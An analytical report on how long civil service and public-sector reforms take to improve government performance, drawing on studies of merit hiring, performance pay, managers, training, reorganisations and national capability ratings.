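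Much of the shift to the merit system came from growth in the workforce. Federal civilian employment rose from about 131,000 to 562,000 between 1884 and 1921, while the number of jobs outside the merit system hardly changed, going from roughly 118,000 to 112,000. The reformers put almost all of the additional jobs under the new rules. A growing government can change the make-up of its staff much faster than the formula suggests, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to leave. A shrinking one, such as the US federal government in 2025, doesn't have this advantage.

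### Georgia's law for new hires only

A more recent law in the US state of Georgia lets us check the formula on a reform that covered a whole administration at once. The law went in the opposite direction from the Pendleton Act by making every state employee hired after 1 July 1996 "at will", meaning that a manager can dismiss them without the long appeals process that protected other staff. Under the Georgia Code's *Composition of classified and unclassified service* (2019), employees who were already in protected posts keep their rights for as long as they stay in a protected post.

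The state had little choice about sparing existing staff. An earlier court case barred the legislature from taking away protection that employees already had, according to the website Ezel's summary of an opinion from Georgia's attorney general. The same summary reports that a majority of the workforce was outside the protected service by 2006. The Daily Signal's *What Georgia Could Teach Trump About How to Drain the Swamp* puts the share working at will by 2012 at over 88%. The Daily Signal is a conservative news site that favours the law and took the number from a conservative policy group, but there is no obvious reason to doubt a simple count.

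If the whole change had come from replacing staff, reaching 88% in sixteen years would imply a replacement rate of about 12% a year. At that rate, the formula gives a share of about 73% in 2006, which fits "a majority", as would any share above half. The true replacement rate was probably lower, because some state jobs had no protection even before 1996, and employees who accepted a promotion into an unprotected post gave up their old rights without leaving the government. Even with both factors speeding up the change, Georgia took around five years to move half of its workforce onto the new terms and more than fifteen to move nearly all of it.

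It is much less clear whether the law improved the state's services. It applied to every agency at once, which left no unreformed agencies for comparison, and Georgia was also changing how it set pay. The University of Georgia researchers Kellough, Nigro and Cornish (2000), in *Report on the Findings of a Survey of Georgia State Employees*, asked staff about both changes. But at a replacement rate of 12%, only about two-fifths of employees would have been working at will by then, so the survey could show what staff thought of the law but not its full effect.

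The federal government now faces this question. The Partnership for Public Service's *At Will Employment What the Federal Government Can Learn from States* (2026) accepts that the federal system deals inadequately with poor performance, the usual argument for making dismissal easier, but criticizes the Trump administration's remedy.

Georgia's law changed the terms of employment rather than exams or qualifications, but it spread as slowly as any hiring reform because it exempted existing staff. Schedule Policy/Career, the federal category described earlier, also removed job protection, but for about 8,000 serving officials on a single day. How soon a reform can have an effect depends less on its subject than on whether it applies to existing staff. This is also true of changes to pay, targets or management.

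### From sorting mail to advising ministers

A clerk in an 1880s post office did the same task thousands of times and could get it right or wrong each time. Much of the skill was knowing the routes, which came with practice, so an office that stopped losing its experienced clerks was bound to do better. Today's claims examiners, tax officers and contracting staff do similar work, handling many cases under detailed rules, and someone with five years in the job is usually much better at it than a newcomer. For work like this, the postal study is reasonable evidence that keeping experienced people improves performance within a few years.

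The post office evidence is a poorer guide to policy work. An official who advises a minister on how to regulate a new technology may meet a given problem only once, so practice counts for less and general ability for more. Selection could therefore matter more than it did in the post office, which would make the benefits larger but slower to arrive. Loyalty is also a harder question, because a minister may reasonably want senior advisers who are willing to carry out the government's programme, whereas a letter carrier's politics make no difference to the mail. Aneja and Xu expect the gains from keeping politics out of administration to vary with an official's seniority and with how far the job depends on which party is in power.

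Before the reform, large numbers of postal workers lost their jobs after elections, while most officials in rich countries today do not. A government that already has a merit system therefore cannot get the same gain again, but it could lose it. The postal evidence suggests that performance would suffer within a few years if new presidents used Schedule Policy/Career to replace thousands of officials after each election. If they seldom used it, there might be little effect either way.

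Most of the remaining benefit of a new hiring reform in such a country would therefore come from better selection, which works slowly. If a reform took effect at the start of 2028, about as fast as the quick cases in the previous section, the agency would have replaced 27% of its staff by the start of 2033 at a rate of 6% a year, or half at 13%. Most of these recruits would be in junior jobs, because people who join through an entry exam usually start near the bottom. In a service that promotes from within, they might need another ten or fifteen years to reach the posts where officials advise ministers directly. A government that wanted better advice sooner would have to recruit experienced people straight into senior posts, or find ways to get more out of its existing advisers.

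## Changing how existing officials are managed

A government can get more out of its existing officials by changing what their pay depends on, who runs their office, whose permission they need, how closely supervisors watch them, or what they know how to do. These changes don't require waiting for anyone to leave, so staff can respond as soon as they understand them. The strongest studies found effects between three months and two years after the change began, but those figures generally exclude the time a government spends preparing the change.

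### Paying tax inspectors by results

Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016), in *Tax Farming Redux*, ran a trial across the whole urban property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. The department divides its territory into 482 circles. Each has three staff, including an inspector who decides what every property owes. Soon after the fiscal year began in July 2011, the department held a public lottery to pick 160 circles for performance pay. Another 58 joined a year later.

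The trial compared three schemes. In the simplest, a team received on average 30% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue, and many staff could double their salaries. The second used the same formula but added about three-quarters of a salary for the best third of circles and subtracted the same amount for the worst third, based on a survey of taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. In the third, a committee of senior tax officials ranked the circles as it saw fit, and the bonus depended on the ranking.

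After one year, circles with performance pay had collected about 10% more than the rest. The gap was about the same after two years, so most of the effect seems to have come in the first year. However, the second figure includes circles that had only just joined. Over the two years, revenue grew by 41% with performance pay and 28% without it.

The inspectors already knew how to raise more money. Some of the first year's gain came from collecting unpaid bills from earlier years, and Khan and colleagues suggest that the easy-to-collect bills then ran out. More came from raising the official value of a small number of expensive properties, whose owners then paid much more tax. Most owners paid no more tax than before, but they reported that the going rate for a bribe had risen by about 32%. An inspector who gives up a bonus by undervaluing a property can ask for a larger bribe in return. Some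 owners pay the bribe, while others decide to pay the tax instead.

The simplest scheme did best, raising revenue from current-year taxes by about 16%. The second raised it by about 8%. The committee's rankings raised it by about 4%, which could be due to chance, and taxpayers rated the department's service slightly worse under that scheme. This is discouraging for jobs whose output nobody can count, because bonuses there would have to depend on someone's judgement.

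A newer trial in the same province had more encouraging results, suggesting that supervisors' judgement may be a workable basis for bonuses if someone checks how they use it. Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri (2026), in *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, compared three bonus schemes for government farm advisers across 131 sub-districts. All three increased contact with farmers. Bonuses tied to digital records of activity mostly produced repeat visits to the same people. When supervisors awarded the bonuses, with light checks on how they did so, they arranged more training sessions over a wider area and showed less favouritism. Poorly served farmers also got better yields.

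Paying people more without asking for anything in return can backfire. According to the International Growth Centre's *Civil service reform* (2019), a summary of research it has funded, police officers in Ghana demanded bribes less often after a pay rise but demanded larger ones, and the total paid in bribes on the roads rose by 23%. Rewards do not have to be money. The same summary gives an early estimate that offering Punjab's tax collectors a chance to earn a better posting raised revenue growth by 44–80% over two years, at no extra cost.

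Performance pay takes longer than twelve months to produce results. Before the main trial, the department ran a year-long pilot in 11 circles and paid the bonuses, partly so that staff would believe in them. A government that decided in December 2026 to follow the same sequence, with the same fiscal year, might start its pilot in July 2027 and the full scheme in July 2028, and have its first annual result in June 2029, two and a half years after the decision. Skipping the pilot would save a year, but staff might not trust the promise enough to change what they do.

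### Better managers in Italy's benefits offices

A new manager can have an effect sooner. Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, used the weighted claim counts of Italy's social security agency to measure each office's output per worker. The data cover 851 managers and 494 offices between 2011 and 2017. Managers move between offices, which makes it possible to tell a good manager from an easy office. The model is

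log productivity = office effect + manager effect + time effect + error

where the office effect is whatever stays the same under every manager. A manager one standard deviation better than average, which roughly means better than five out of six colleagues, raises an office's productivity by 10%.

In a 2020 version of the paper, Fenizia also measured how quickly the gain appeared. Productivity was flat in the year before a better manager arrived, began to rise in the quarter of the change, and settled at its new level one quarter later. No other reform covered here has such a short and well-measured delay. Special attention from researchers doesn't explain the result, since the managers were moving in the ordinary course of their careers.

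About three-quarters of the productivity gain came from doing the same work with fewer people. Six quarters after a change of manager, offices whose new manager was 10% better than the old one had 4.9% fewer staff, while their output had risen by only 1.7%, too little to distinguish from chance. Managers could rarely fire anyone, and a hiring freeze had been in force since 2008. Staff numbers fell because older employees retired, mostly within six months of the new manager's arrival. Agency staff told Fenizia that good managers tend to give the prestigious, better-paid tasks to people other than senior employees, which may be why they decided to retire. The agency's quality index, which combines speed and error rates, did not worsen.

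A finance ministry that wants to save money would benefit from a 10% gain in output per worker, however it was achieved. But an unemployment office facing a wave of job losses from AI would need to process more claims, so the 1.7% is the more relevant number there. The office could process more claims only if the government used the savings to hire people where the queues were longest.

A government can decide where its managers work, even if it cannot make them all better at once. Fenizia found that the agency tended to put its best managers in its least productive offices, apparently to even out the service, and estimated that moving them to the largest and most productive offices would raise total output by at least 6.9%. Fenizia (2024), in *Regional Differences in Public-Sector Productivity and Managerial Talent*, found that such a reshuffle would also widen the gaps between offices,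 so the people served by the weaker ones might object. Italian law makes managers of the main offices move every five years, so a reshuffle that waited for vacancies would take about five years.

Good managers can leave, too. In 2014 Italy capped the salaries of its top public managers. Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues (2025), in *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance*, found that affected managers became ten percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and the most productive were especially likely to leave. The cap reduced the productivity of public management by about 2% and saved 0.1% of employment costs.

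### Fewer approvals for purchasing officers

Many governments require an outside official to approve a purchase before the treasury pays for it. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, tested the effect of shifting some authority from that official to the purchasing officer. Their trial covered 600 officers in 26 districts of Punjab. One group received more authority, another received bonuses for good purchasing, a third received both, and the rest carried on as before.

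Officers with more authority paid 9% less for comparable goods, with no loss of quality. They saved most where the outside official tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Suppliers probably charge more when they expect to wait months for payment, so a faster decision can be worth more than a careful one. Bonuses alone achieved little except where approvals came promptly, because officers can't do much to earn a bonus while they wait for someone else to approve a purchase.

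The trial ran over two fiscal years, so the saving appeared within two years. Prices could have fallen much sooner, since an officer can use the new authority on the next purchase. Measuring the change took longer because, according to the International Growth Centre, the government and the researchers first had to build an online system to record what more than 1,500 public bodies were buying, so that they could compare prices. Another government could remove the approvals without such a system, but it would struggle to tell whether this had saved money.

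Giving officials more freedom could increase corruption. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the trial, nevertheless argues that approval in advance is probably "doing more harm than good" in many places, and suggests giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. This seems right where approvals are slow and the outside officials who grant them are no more honest than the buyers. Countries with quick, honest approvals have less to gain, and those with weak auditors could lose money.

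### Monitoring by phone

Monitoring may work better when it does not make anyone wait. In a trial in Paraguay, the government gave farm advisers mobile phones that let supervisors see where they were. The International Growth Centre reports that the advisers felt more closely watched and visited more farmers, and that the visits were no shorter or worse. An effect like this should appear within weeks, because an adviser knows from the first day that a supervisor can check. Extending the scheme to more workers takes longer. Paraguay's planning ministry ordered wider use of the phones in 2016 and helped to equip 700 health, farm and childcare workers during 2017.

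In a trial with teachers in Uganda, reports by text message improved attendance only when money depended on them and the head teacher was responsible for the monitoring. This suggests that monitoring alone is not enough. Even where it changes behaviour, it changes the behaviour that is recorded. A phone can show that an adviser spent an hour on a farm, but the farmer may have learned nothing.

### Six hours of training in Ghana

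The best evidence from central ministries is on training. Ghana's civil servants below the rank of director take a two-week course every three to five years and need it to qualify for promotion. *Training for Productivity* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017), the public registration of a trial there, describes a plan to add three two-hour classes to half of that year's courses. Officials would learn to identify a problem in their own division, work out what stood in the way of fixing it and write a plan. The researchers expected about 700 people to attend the courses, roughly half of them with the new classes. They also planned to invite the whole divisions of about 100 participants to a one-day group session.

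Azulai, Rasul and colleagues, in *Can training improve organisational culture?*, found that the training had improved both workplace culture and performance 6–18 months later. All of the improvement came from training individuals. *Ideas Generation in Hierarchical Bureaucracies*, a 2025 version of the study by Fornasari, Rasul and colleagues, explains why the group sessions did less. Individuals came away more willing to raise small ideas with colleagues, and some of these ideas led to better procedures. Divisions that trained together followed the habits of their hierarchy and planned expensive changes to the whole civil service, which they had no power to make.

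It is encouraging that six hours of classes taught by the civil service's own trainers could do this much. But the measures rely partly on officials' answers to surveys, and colleagues can become more open to ideas without producing better policy. Trained officials also return to the same supervisors. *Innovation, voice, and hierarchy in the public sector*, which draws on 51 interviews and 744 plans written by Ghanaian officials, found that most officials had worthwhile ideas and that supervisors' hostility was the main thing that stopped them from speaking up. It might have been better to train the supervisors first.

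The full effect would also come years after the first. About a quarter of the service attends the course each year, so it would take around four years for everyone below director to take the new classes, and the last group's improvement would show up six months or more after that. A government could speed this up by running extra sessions.

### How long the gains last

None of these studies can establish whether the gains last beyond two years. The Punjab tax trial measured outcomes for two years, Fenizia followed offices for 18 months after a change of manager, and the training study stopped at 18 months.

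There are reasons to expect these gains to fade somewhat. A second good manager in the same Italian office would have fewer employees left to encourage to retire, and Punjab's inspectors could collect an old unpaid bill only once. Bonuses based on past revenue also give staff a reason to hold back if a good year raises next year's benchmark, which economists call the ratchet effect. Khan and colleagues thought this a minor concern in Punjab because most inspectors move to a new circle every two or three years. It would matter more in a service where staff stay in the same post for longer.

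The attention given to a scheme may also fade. Inspectors in the tax trial had training sessions, quizzes and quarterly meetings, and the province's most senior politician had approved the project. The researchers also surveyed about 12,000 properties to measure the accuracy of assessments and taxpayers' satisfaction. A department running the scheme alone in its tenth year, under a minister with other interests, might do none of this. GSDRC reports that reforms focused narrowly on pay, performance management or monitoring have been difficult to implement and have not always brought clear benefits. This is less encouraging than the trial results, perhaps because trials include only governments that have agreed to take part, and so leave out reforms that are announced but never carried out.

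A government that wants better performance in the next three years could accept a gain that fades, while one that wants it in fifteen years would have to keep renewing the gain.

### Policy advice, regulation and emergencies

Almost all of these results come from work whose output can be counted, which is why GSDRC considers the evidence on performance pay in core ministries uncertain. One way around this is to count finished projects. The International Growth Centre (2017) reports that civil servants in Ghana never started 21% of their planned projects and fully completed only 34%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but completion rates don't measure whether the projects were worth doing.

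A study of more than 6,000 projects in Nigeria used similar measures and found that organisations which gave officials more autonomy completed more projects, and to a higher standard. The study was not an experiment, so the link may exist because well-run organisations trust their staff more. But its results are in the same direction as the purchasing trial's and cover a much wider range of work. The International Growth Centre adds that bonuses and performance targets may do harm when someone has to judge performance subjectively.

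The closest thing to a test on policy analysis is *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018), which asked public officials in Ethiopia for basic facts relevant to their work and compared the answers with reliable data. Almost half were wrong by at least 50%, as if an official believed that a district of 100,000 people had 150,000. Short briefings reduced the errors by a quarter of a standard deviation, though the effect depended on whether officials' organisations gave them a reason to care. A briefing can work on the day someone reads it. It removes one cause of bad advice, but an official who knows a district's population can still recommend the wrong policy for it.

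Regulation is more like tax inspection. An official decides how strictly to treat a firm, and the firm may be willing to pay for leniency. If regulators earned a bonus for each violation they found, some firms would start to obey the rules and others would pay larger bribes to have their violations overlooked, as happened with property tax in Punjab. In a country with little bribery, the more likely problem is that inspectors would look for violations that are easy to find instead of dangerous ones.

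Emergencies are harder still, because they are rare and each one is different. Of the changes tested, more authority over purchases seems the most likely to help, since an agency that needs generators this week cannot wait for approval at the end of the fiscal year. Good managers would probably help too, for the same reason they help elsewhere, but nobody has measured how much. The case for bonuses is the weakest, both in emergencies and in policy advice.

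The table gives the time from the start of each change. Preparation comes on top.

| Lever and place | Time to effect | Size of effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay for tax staff, Punjab | 1 year | Revenue about 10% higher | Going rate for bribes rose by about 32% |
| Better managers, Italy | 3 to 6 months after the manager arrives | Productivity 10% higher for a manager one standard deviation better | Most of the gain came from staff retiring, with little extra output |
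| More authority for purchasing officers, Punjab | 2 years at most | Prices 9% lower | Gains may be small where approvals are already quick |
| Phone monitoring of farm advisers, Paraguay | Probably weeks, plus about a year to equip 700 staff | More visits to farmers | Visits are easier to check than the quality of advice |
| Training individual officials, Ghana | 6 to 18 months, and over 4 years to reach everyone | Better workplace culture and performance | Hostile supervisors, and partly survey-based measures |

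## How often reforms fail and how slowly whole administrations improve

Ordinary reforms often make much less progress than the ones researchers have tested in trials, so a forecast based only on the trials will be too optimistic. Whole administrations have also tended to improve far more slowly than single offices.

### Thirty-four attempts to reward performance

Performance pay for Punjab's tax inspectors raised revenue within a year, but governments that have tried something similar across a whole civil service have had much less success. *Civil Service Reform and Performance Management in Ghana and Zambia Since 1990* (Williams and Yecalo-Tecle, 2019) traces more than two dozen reforms through official reports, earlier studies and 60 interviews. The interviewees included people who had designed the reforms and ordinary officials, who could report whether anything had changed in their own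 work.

Neither government managed to keep rewards or penalties tied to individual performance. The schemes all worked in roughly the same way. An official and a supervisor agreed on targets at the start of the year, and the supervisor assessed the results at the end. The assessment was meant to affect pay, promotion or contract renewal. In practice the targets were often vague and almost everyone got a good assessment, so there was nobody to single out for a reward or a penalty.

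Some officials still found the process useful because it made them discuss their responsibilities and set targets. Williams and Yecalo-Tecle suggest that governments might gain more from appraisals by dropping the incentives, since officials are more candid about their targets when their pay doesn't depend on meeting them. This is plausible, but interviews with officials are weaker evidence than the tax receipts in Punjab.

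Williams later extended the history to Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa. In *What Does Reform Look Like?* (Williams, 2026), a chapter of *Reform as Process*, he counts 131 reforms in the six countries over about three decades. Each government started one every 1.3 years on average. None met all its goals, but nearly all met some. Williams warns that the count depends on where one reform ends and the next begins, and that success depends on how ambitious the goals were.

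The same six governments tried 34 times to link officials' rewards to their performance, including ten times in Ghana. Only two of these attempts delivered any of the promised rewards, and none delivered penalties, according to Phillips and Williams (2026) in *Why civil service reform fails (and what actually works)*, a podcast about the book.

A Zambian programme called PSCAP is an example of partial success. It began in 2000 and ended in 2005, though its planners had expected it to run in three phases until 2013. One part gave ministries small grants for quick improvements to public services, but many ministries asked for cars and computers instead. An internal review found that 15 of the 38 projects had an observable effect on services. Another part tried to link rewards to an existing appraisal system, but outside reviews in 2005 and 2008 found that it had not done so.

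Failure also lengthens the payoff lag, because a government that fails often tries again. If every attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of working, then on average

years until a reform works = years per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt works

If each attempt at reform takes five years and has a one in two chance of success, a government would need ten years on average to succeed, although a study of only the successful reforms would report a lag of five. The wait could be longer if the same obstacle defeats every attempt, as may have happened with performance rewards in Ghana, or shorter if officials learn from their mistakes.

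### Why reforms stall

Many reforms fail before anyone can find out whether the idea was good. Williams quotes the reform scholar Charles Polidano, who wrote that they fail because "they never get past the implementation stage at all". Opponents block them, or officials carry them out half-heartedly.

Politicians' self-interest explains part of this, mainly where a reform threatens jobs. In the 1990s Zambia planned to lay off a quarter of its civil servants. Unions resisted, severance payments were expensive, and the government saved very little. The government also targeted "nonessential" staff, which left some hospitals with surgeons but nobody to clear the operating rooms. But politicians have less reason to oppose one-stop service centres or better planning, and these reforms also fell short. Foreign donors cannot fully explain the pattern either, since fewer than a quarter of the 131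 reforms were donor projects.

Phillips and Williams put more of the blame on reforms that leaders design and impose through formal rules. Rules work best for actions that an outsider can check, such as completing a form. It is harder to check whether an official warned another team about a problem or followed the spirit of a policy. If managers have to score such work anyway, they tend to set easy targets and give everyone similar marks. Reforms run as separate projects, with their own budgets and end dates, also encourage staff to wait for things to return to normal.

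Williams also argues that a reform closely linked to one leader is bound to be reversed when that leader moves on, but his own data offer only limited support for this. He found no clear pattern between elections and when reforms started or ended. When Senegal's president lost office in 2012, his successor relaunched the reform plan under a new name with identical components. Reversal is a real risk, especially for disputed reforms such as Schedule F, but new governments have little interest in undoing many dull administrative changes.

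His alternative is to start small, let teams solve their own problems, and use new formal rules only as a last resort. Some first effects could come quickly, because a team can change its habits without waiting for a law. The full effect would be hard to date, because this kind of improvement has no planned end. Nobody has tested the approach across a whole government in the way researchers tested performance pay in Punjab.

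### The record of the World Bank and of Britain

The World Bank's independent evaluators reviewed its lending for public-sector reform between 1999 and 2006. Civil-service performance improved in fewer than half of the borrowing countries, according to a summary of their report, *Public Sector Reform* (Webb, de Asis and colleagues, 2008). Most borrowers improved in at least one of the areas studied, which also included budgeting and tax collection. Civil-service reform was therefore one of the harder kinds, though the evaluators considered it essential for keeping gains in the other areas.

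Reforms failed partly because governments under pressure to cut their wage bills often planned job cuts and pay changes that were politically unrealistic. The evaluators saw some success where governments worked on merit-based hiring and promotion instead.

The evaluation probably counts some slow reforms as failures. A country that borrowed in 2004 had only two years to show an improvement before the period ended. If its reform needed five years, the evaluators would have found no improvement, even if the reform was on course to succeed. On the other hand, an improvement in a country that borrowed may have had nothing to do with the loan.

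Rich countries have a mixed record as well. Christopher Hood and Ruth Dixon's *A Government That Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015) examined three decades of reform in British central government. Governments of both main parties had promised lower costs and better service. Hood and Dixon found that running costs rose even after adjusting for inflation, while complaints and legal challenges rose sharply. They concluded that government cost somewhat more and worked somewhat worse than before.

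Complaints are an imperfect measure because people may have become more willing to complain, or found it easier. Costs might also have risen further without the reforms, and there is no unreformed Britain to compare with. Even so, thirty years is long enough for slow benefits to appear, and large ones should have been visible. The result is similar to that in the American customs houses, where exams brought in better-qualified staff without a measurable gain in cost-effectiveness.

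### What reorganisations cost

Reform can also make performance worse for a time. The clearest estimates come from Britain, where a prime minister can create, merge or abolish departments almost at will. *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimates that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, reports about £19 million more in lost productivity while staff adjust, although the think tank's own summary can be read as putting that loss at up to £34 million.

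The productivity estimate assumes that a fifth of the staff become 20% less productive for ten months, as Dunton explains in the magazine Civil Service World. That would reduce the department's output by 4% during those months. In practice the disruption often lasts longer.

The benefits take longer still. White and Dunleavy's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments*, an earlier study based on interviews with senior officials, advises governments to expect at least two years before any concrete benefit. If a reorganised department then became 2% more productive, it would need another 20 months to make up for the output it lost. It would break even three years and eight months after the change, not counting the set-up costs.

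Many departments do not last that long. Gordon Brown created a department for innovation, universities and skills in 2007, and the government merged it into another within two years. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology after about three and a half years. The Cabinet Office would take over its work on AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). If the usual estimate applies, some of the British government's AI officials will be less productive until about May 2027.

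Mergers can also drive out the people a department most needs. Britain's 2020 merger of its foreign and development ministries cost at least £24.7 million, and turnover in one senior grade nearly doubled, according to Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham's approach* (2026). According to the same article, some reorganisations, including those that created the tax authority and the welfare department, have lasted because there was a sound reason for them.

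Britain's flexibility has advantages too. Kattel (2026), in *The Moving Ministry*, points out that a state that can easily move its departments can also adapt quickly. But he notes that innovation also depends on stable organisations, which build expertise and trust over years and often decades. Moving the AI Security Institute could be a good decision, but the disruption comes before any benefit.

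### Brazilian schools after a change of mayor

Staff turnover can do damage within a year. In Brazil, mayors control most primary schools and can replace many of their staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the governing party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Luck largely decides such close races, so the two groups of towns should otherwise have been alike.

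New mayors took office in January, and pupils sat a national exam that November. Scores were 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower in towns where a new party had taken office. A fall of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th percentile. This is small for one child, but it is an average across all pupils in the town's schools, and it is roughly a third of the effect of some of the most successful education programmes.

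An earlier version, Akhtari and colleagues (2018), gives more detail on the cause. A change of party raised the share of schools with a new head by 28 percentage points and the share of teachers who were new to their school by 11 points. The new heads had less experience, and staff reported less training and less cooperation with colleagues. In the same towns, schools that the mayor did not control had no clear change in staffing or scores, which makes a local recession or a crime wave an unlikely explanation. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos 2023) reproduced the main results.

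Three and five years after the election, the estimated effect on younger pupils was still negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Scores may have recovered, or the harm may have continued at a level the study could not detect.

Damage probably comes faster than repair where a service depends on experience. A mayor can remove a good head teacher in a day, and the replacement may need years to learn as much. The American post offices took up to eight years to get the full benefit of keeping their clerks. But some repairs are as quick as the damage was in Brazil. Italian benefits offices became more productive within six months of getting a better manager.

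A government that expects transformative AI soon could therefore gain a good deal by avoiding unnecessary upheaval. Leaving a competent office alone takes no preparation, and the benefit begins immediately. The argument is weaker for offices that perform badly, since leaving them alone would only preserve their problems.

### How quickly national ratings rise

The best-known estimates of how fast a whole administration can improve come from Pritchett and de Weijer (2010), in *Fragile States*, a background paper for the World Bank. Fragile states are countries whose governments lack the will or the ability to carry out basic functions. Pritchett and de Weijer estimated how long such a country would need to reach an adequate standard, and asked whether donors' three-to-five-year plans were realistic.

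They used a commercial risk guide that rates the quality of each country's bureaucracy from 0 to 4. The average fragile state scored 1.0. They chose 2.5 as "good enough", about the level of Kenya or Malawi at the time, and calculated

years needed = (target rating − current rating) ÷ points gained per year

The gap is 1.5 points, so the answer depends entirely on the assumed pace. Most of the paces come from what countries achieved between 1985 and 2009.

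| Assumed pace | Points gained per year | Years from 1.0 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fragile state | Below zero | Never |
| Average of other countries | 0.013 | 116 |
| Fragile states since independence, if they began at zero | 0.02 | 75 |
| Average of the 20 fastest improvers | 0.075 | 20 |
| Guyana, the single fastest | 0.125 | 12 |

Guyana rose from 0 to 3 in 24 years, or 0.125 points a year. At that rate, a rise of 1.5 points would take 12 years. Pritchett and de Weijer consider this figure almost certainly too optimistic for a typical country, because it assumes an exceptional pace. The 20-year figure is also optimistic, because it is based on countries that had already turned out to be the fastest, and no government can know in advance that it will be one of them.

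The other measures give similar results. At the pace of the 20 fastest improvers, a typical fragile state would need 27 years to reach an adequate rating for corruption and 36 years to reach one on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness. Even at the pace of the best performer, the shortest time for any measure is just over ten years.

In *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016) combined ratings for 102 developing countries on a scale from 0 (typically Somalia) to 10 (typically Singapore). They classed 49 of the countries as weak or very weak, and 36 of those had been getting worse. Of the 13 that were improving, only three would reach a strong rating this century at their recent pace. Of the 45 countries in the middle, 31 were also declining.

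### Problems with the ratings

All these estimates rely on outsiders' ratings of governments. Andrews and colleagues found correlations above 0.83 between their three sources' ratings of how capable governments were. When they compared how fast countries were changing, the correlation between two of the sources was only 0.55. Estimates of how long improvement takes depend on the pace of change, which the ratings measure less well.

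Another problem with the World Bank's scores is that, in the data both studies used, the Bank rescaled them every year to compare countries with one another. If every government had improved equally, no score would have risen. Pritchett and de Weijer calculate that a fragile state improving at the average pace of non-fragile countries would need 2,646 years to reach an adequate score for government effectiveness. That figure mostly reflects how the scale works and is weak evidence about real governments. The risk guide's ratings don't have this flaw, so the estimates of 12 and 20 years are more useful.

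Raters may also give credit for appearances. Pritchett and de Weijer describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without doing the same job. A government can give a police force uniforms, ranks and an organisation chart much faster than it can get the force to enforce the law. Zambia's appraisal forms are another example. If raters reward such changes, some of the fastest improvers may have improved less than their scores suggest, and real improvement would take even longer.

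A national average also hides large differences between agencies. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 and runs the world's largest elections, but struggles with many everyday services. A planner who cares about one agency, such as the unemployment office, should give more weight to evidence about similar agencies than to the national rating.

The estimates describe governments that had to build basic abilities for the first time, which is the most important objection to applying them to rich countries. A country that once had a capable tax office or purchasing service may only need to repair it. That should be faster, because the laws, records and training courses already exist and some of the experienced people who left might come back.

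Iraq's score for the quality of its regulation rose by about 0.155 points a year between 1996 and 2008, while Romania's rose by 0.065. Pritchett and de Weijer describe Iraq's rise as a recovery from a disastrous level to a very bad one, whereas Romania moved from below average to a good standard. It may well be easier for a country to regain quality it has lost than to reach a level it has never had, so Iraq's pace is a poor basis for forecasts about Britain or the United States. Rich countries also start near the top of most scales, which leaves little room for their ratings to rise.

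### The three-to-five-year rule

Practitioners often use a simpler rule. IFIT's *Civil Service Reform in Times of Transition* (2020), a guide from an organisation that advises countries emerging from conflict or authoritarian rule, says that small changes can happen within six months. It estimates that larger reforms are unlikely to have much visible effect for three to five years or more, and that the changes need "well over a decade to take root". The guide draws on reforms in countries from Albania to Nigeria but gives no data for the rule, so the rule is best treated as the judgement of experienced people.

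The rule seems to overestimate how long some individual reforms take in a capable government. Determined governments have put new rules into force in ten to eighteen months, and changes to how existing staff are managed have taken three months to two years to show an effect. Together, that is about one to three and a half years, so a reform decided on in December 2026 would first show an effect between January 2028 and mid-2030. The rule implies a date between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031, or later.

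The rule that reform takes "well over a decade" is more believable for a whole administration. A government cannot give every agency a better manager at once, few ministers can supervise twenty difficult changes together, and some of the reforms will fail. The rule also fits the American merit system, which took almost four decades to grow from a tenth of federal jobs to four-fifths. For an improvement that citizens would notice in several services, three to five years seems a reasonable guess, provided that the government sticks with the reform.

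Trying to improve faster can backfire. Pritchett and de Weijer compare a weak government to an injured athlete, who can make the injury worse by putting weight on it too soon. An agency with a new payment system and half-trained staff might cope with its normal work, then collapse if a minister gives it an emergency programme to run as well. This danger is greatest in fragile states, but a rich country's unemployment offices could face something similar if AI caused sudden job losses during a reform.

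### Georgia's traffic police

A large reform can work much faster, as one did in the country of Georgia. Mikheil Saakashvili's government took office in January 2004, two months after the Rose Revolution. That summer it dismissed the entire traffic police, about 16,000 officers by most accounts, who were notorious for stopping drivers to demand bribes. In August it replaced them with a much smaller patrol police, with new recruits and far better pay. Drivers soon noticed that officers had stopped asking for money, and surveys later in the decade found that bribes to the police were rare and public trust was high.

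The first effect therefore came within about a year of the government taking office, well ahead of the three-to-five-year rule. The rule's second half is harder to judge. Petty bribery on the roads remained rare after Saakashvili's party lost power in 2012, so that improvement seems to have taken root. But less bribery did not guarantee that the police would respect people's rights. They violently broke up opposition protests in 2007, and later governments also used them against demonstrators.

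The replacement formula explains Georgia's speed, because the government replaced all the traffic officers in one summer instead of waiting for them to leave. It had just won an overwhelming majority, so opponents could do little to stop it. The result was easy to see, since every driver knew whether an officer had asked for a bribe. The case is famous because it worked, which makes it a poor guide to how often mass dismissals succeed.

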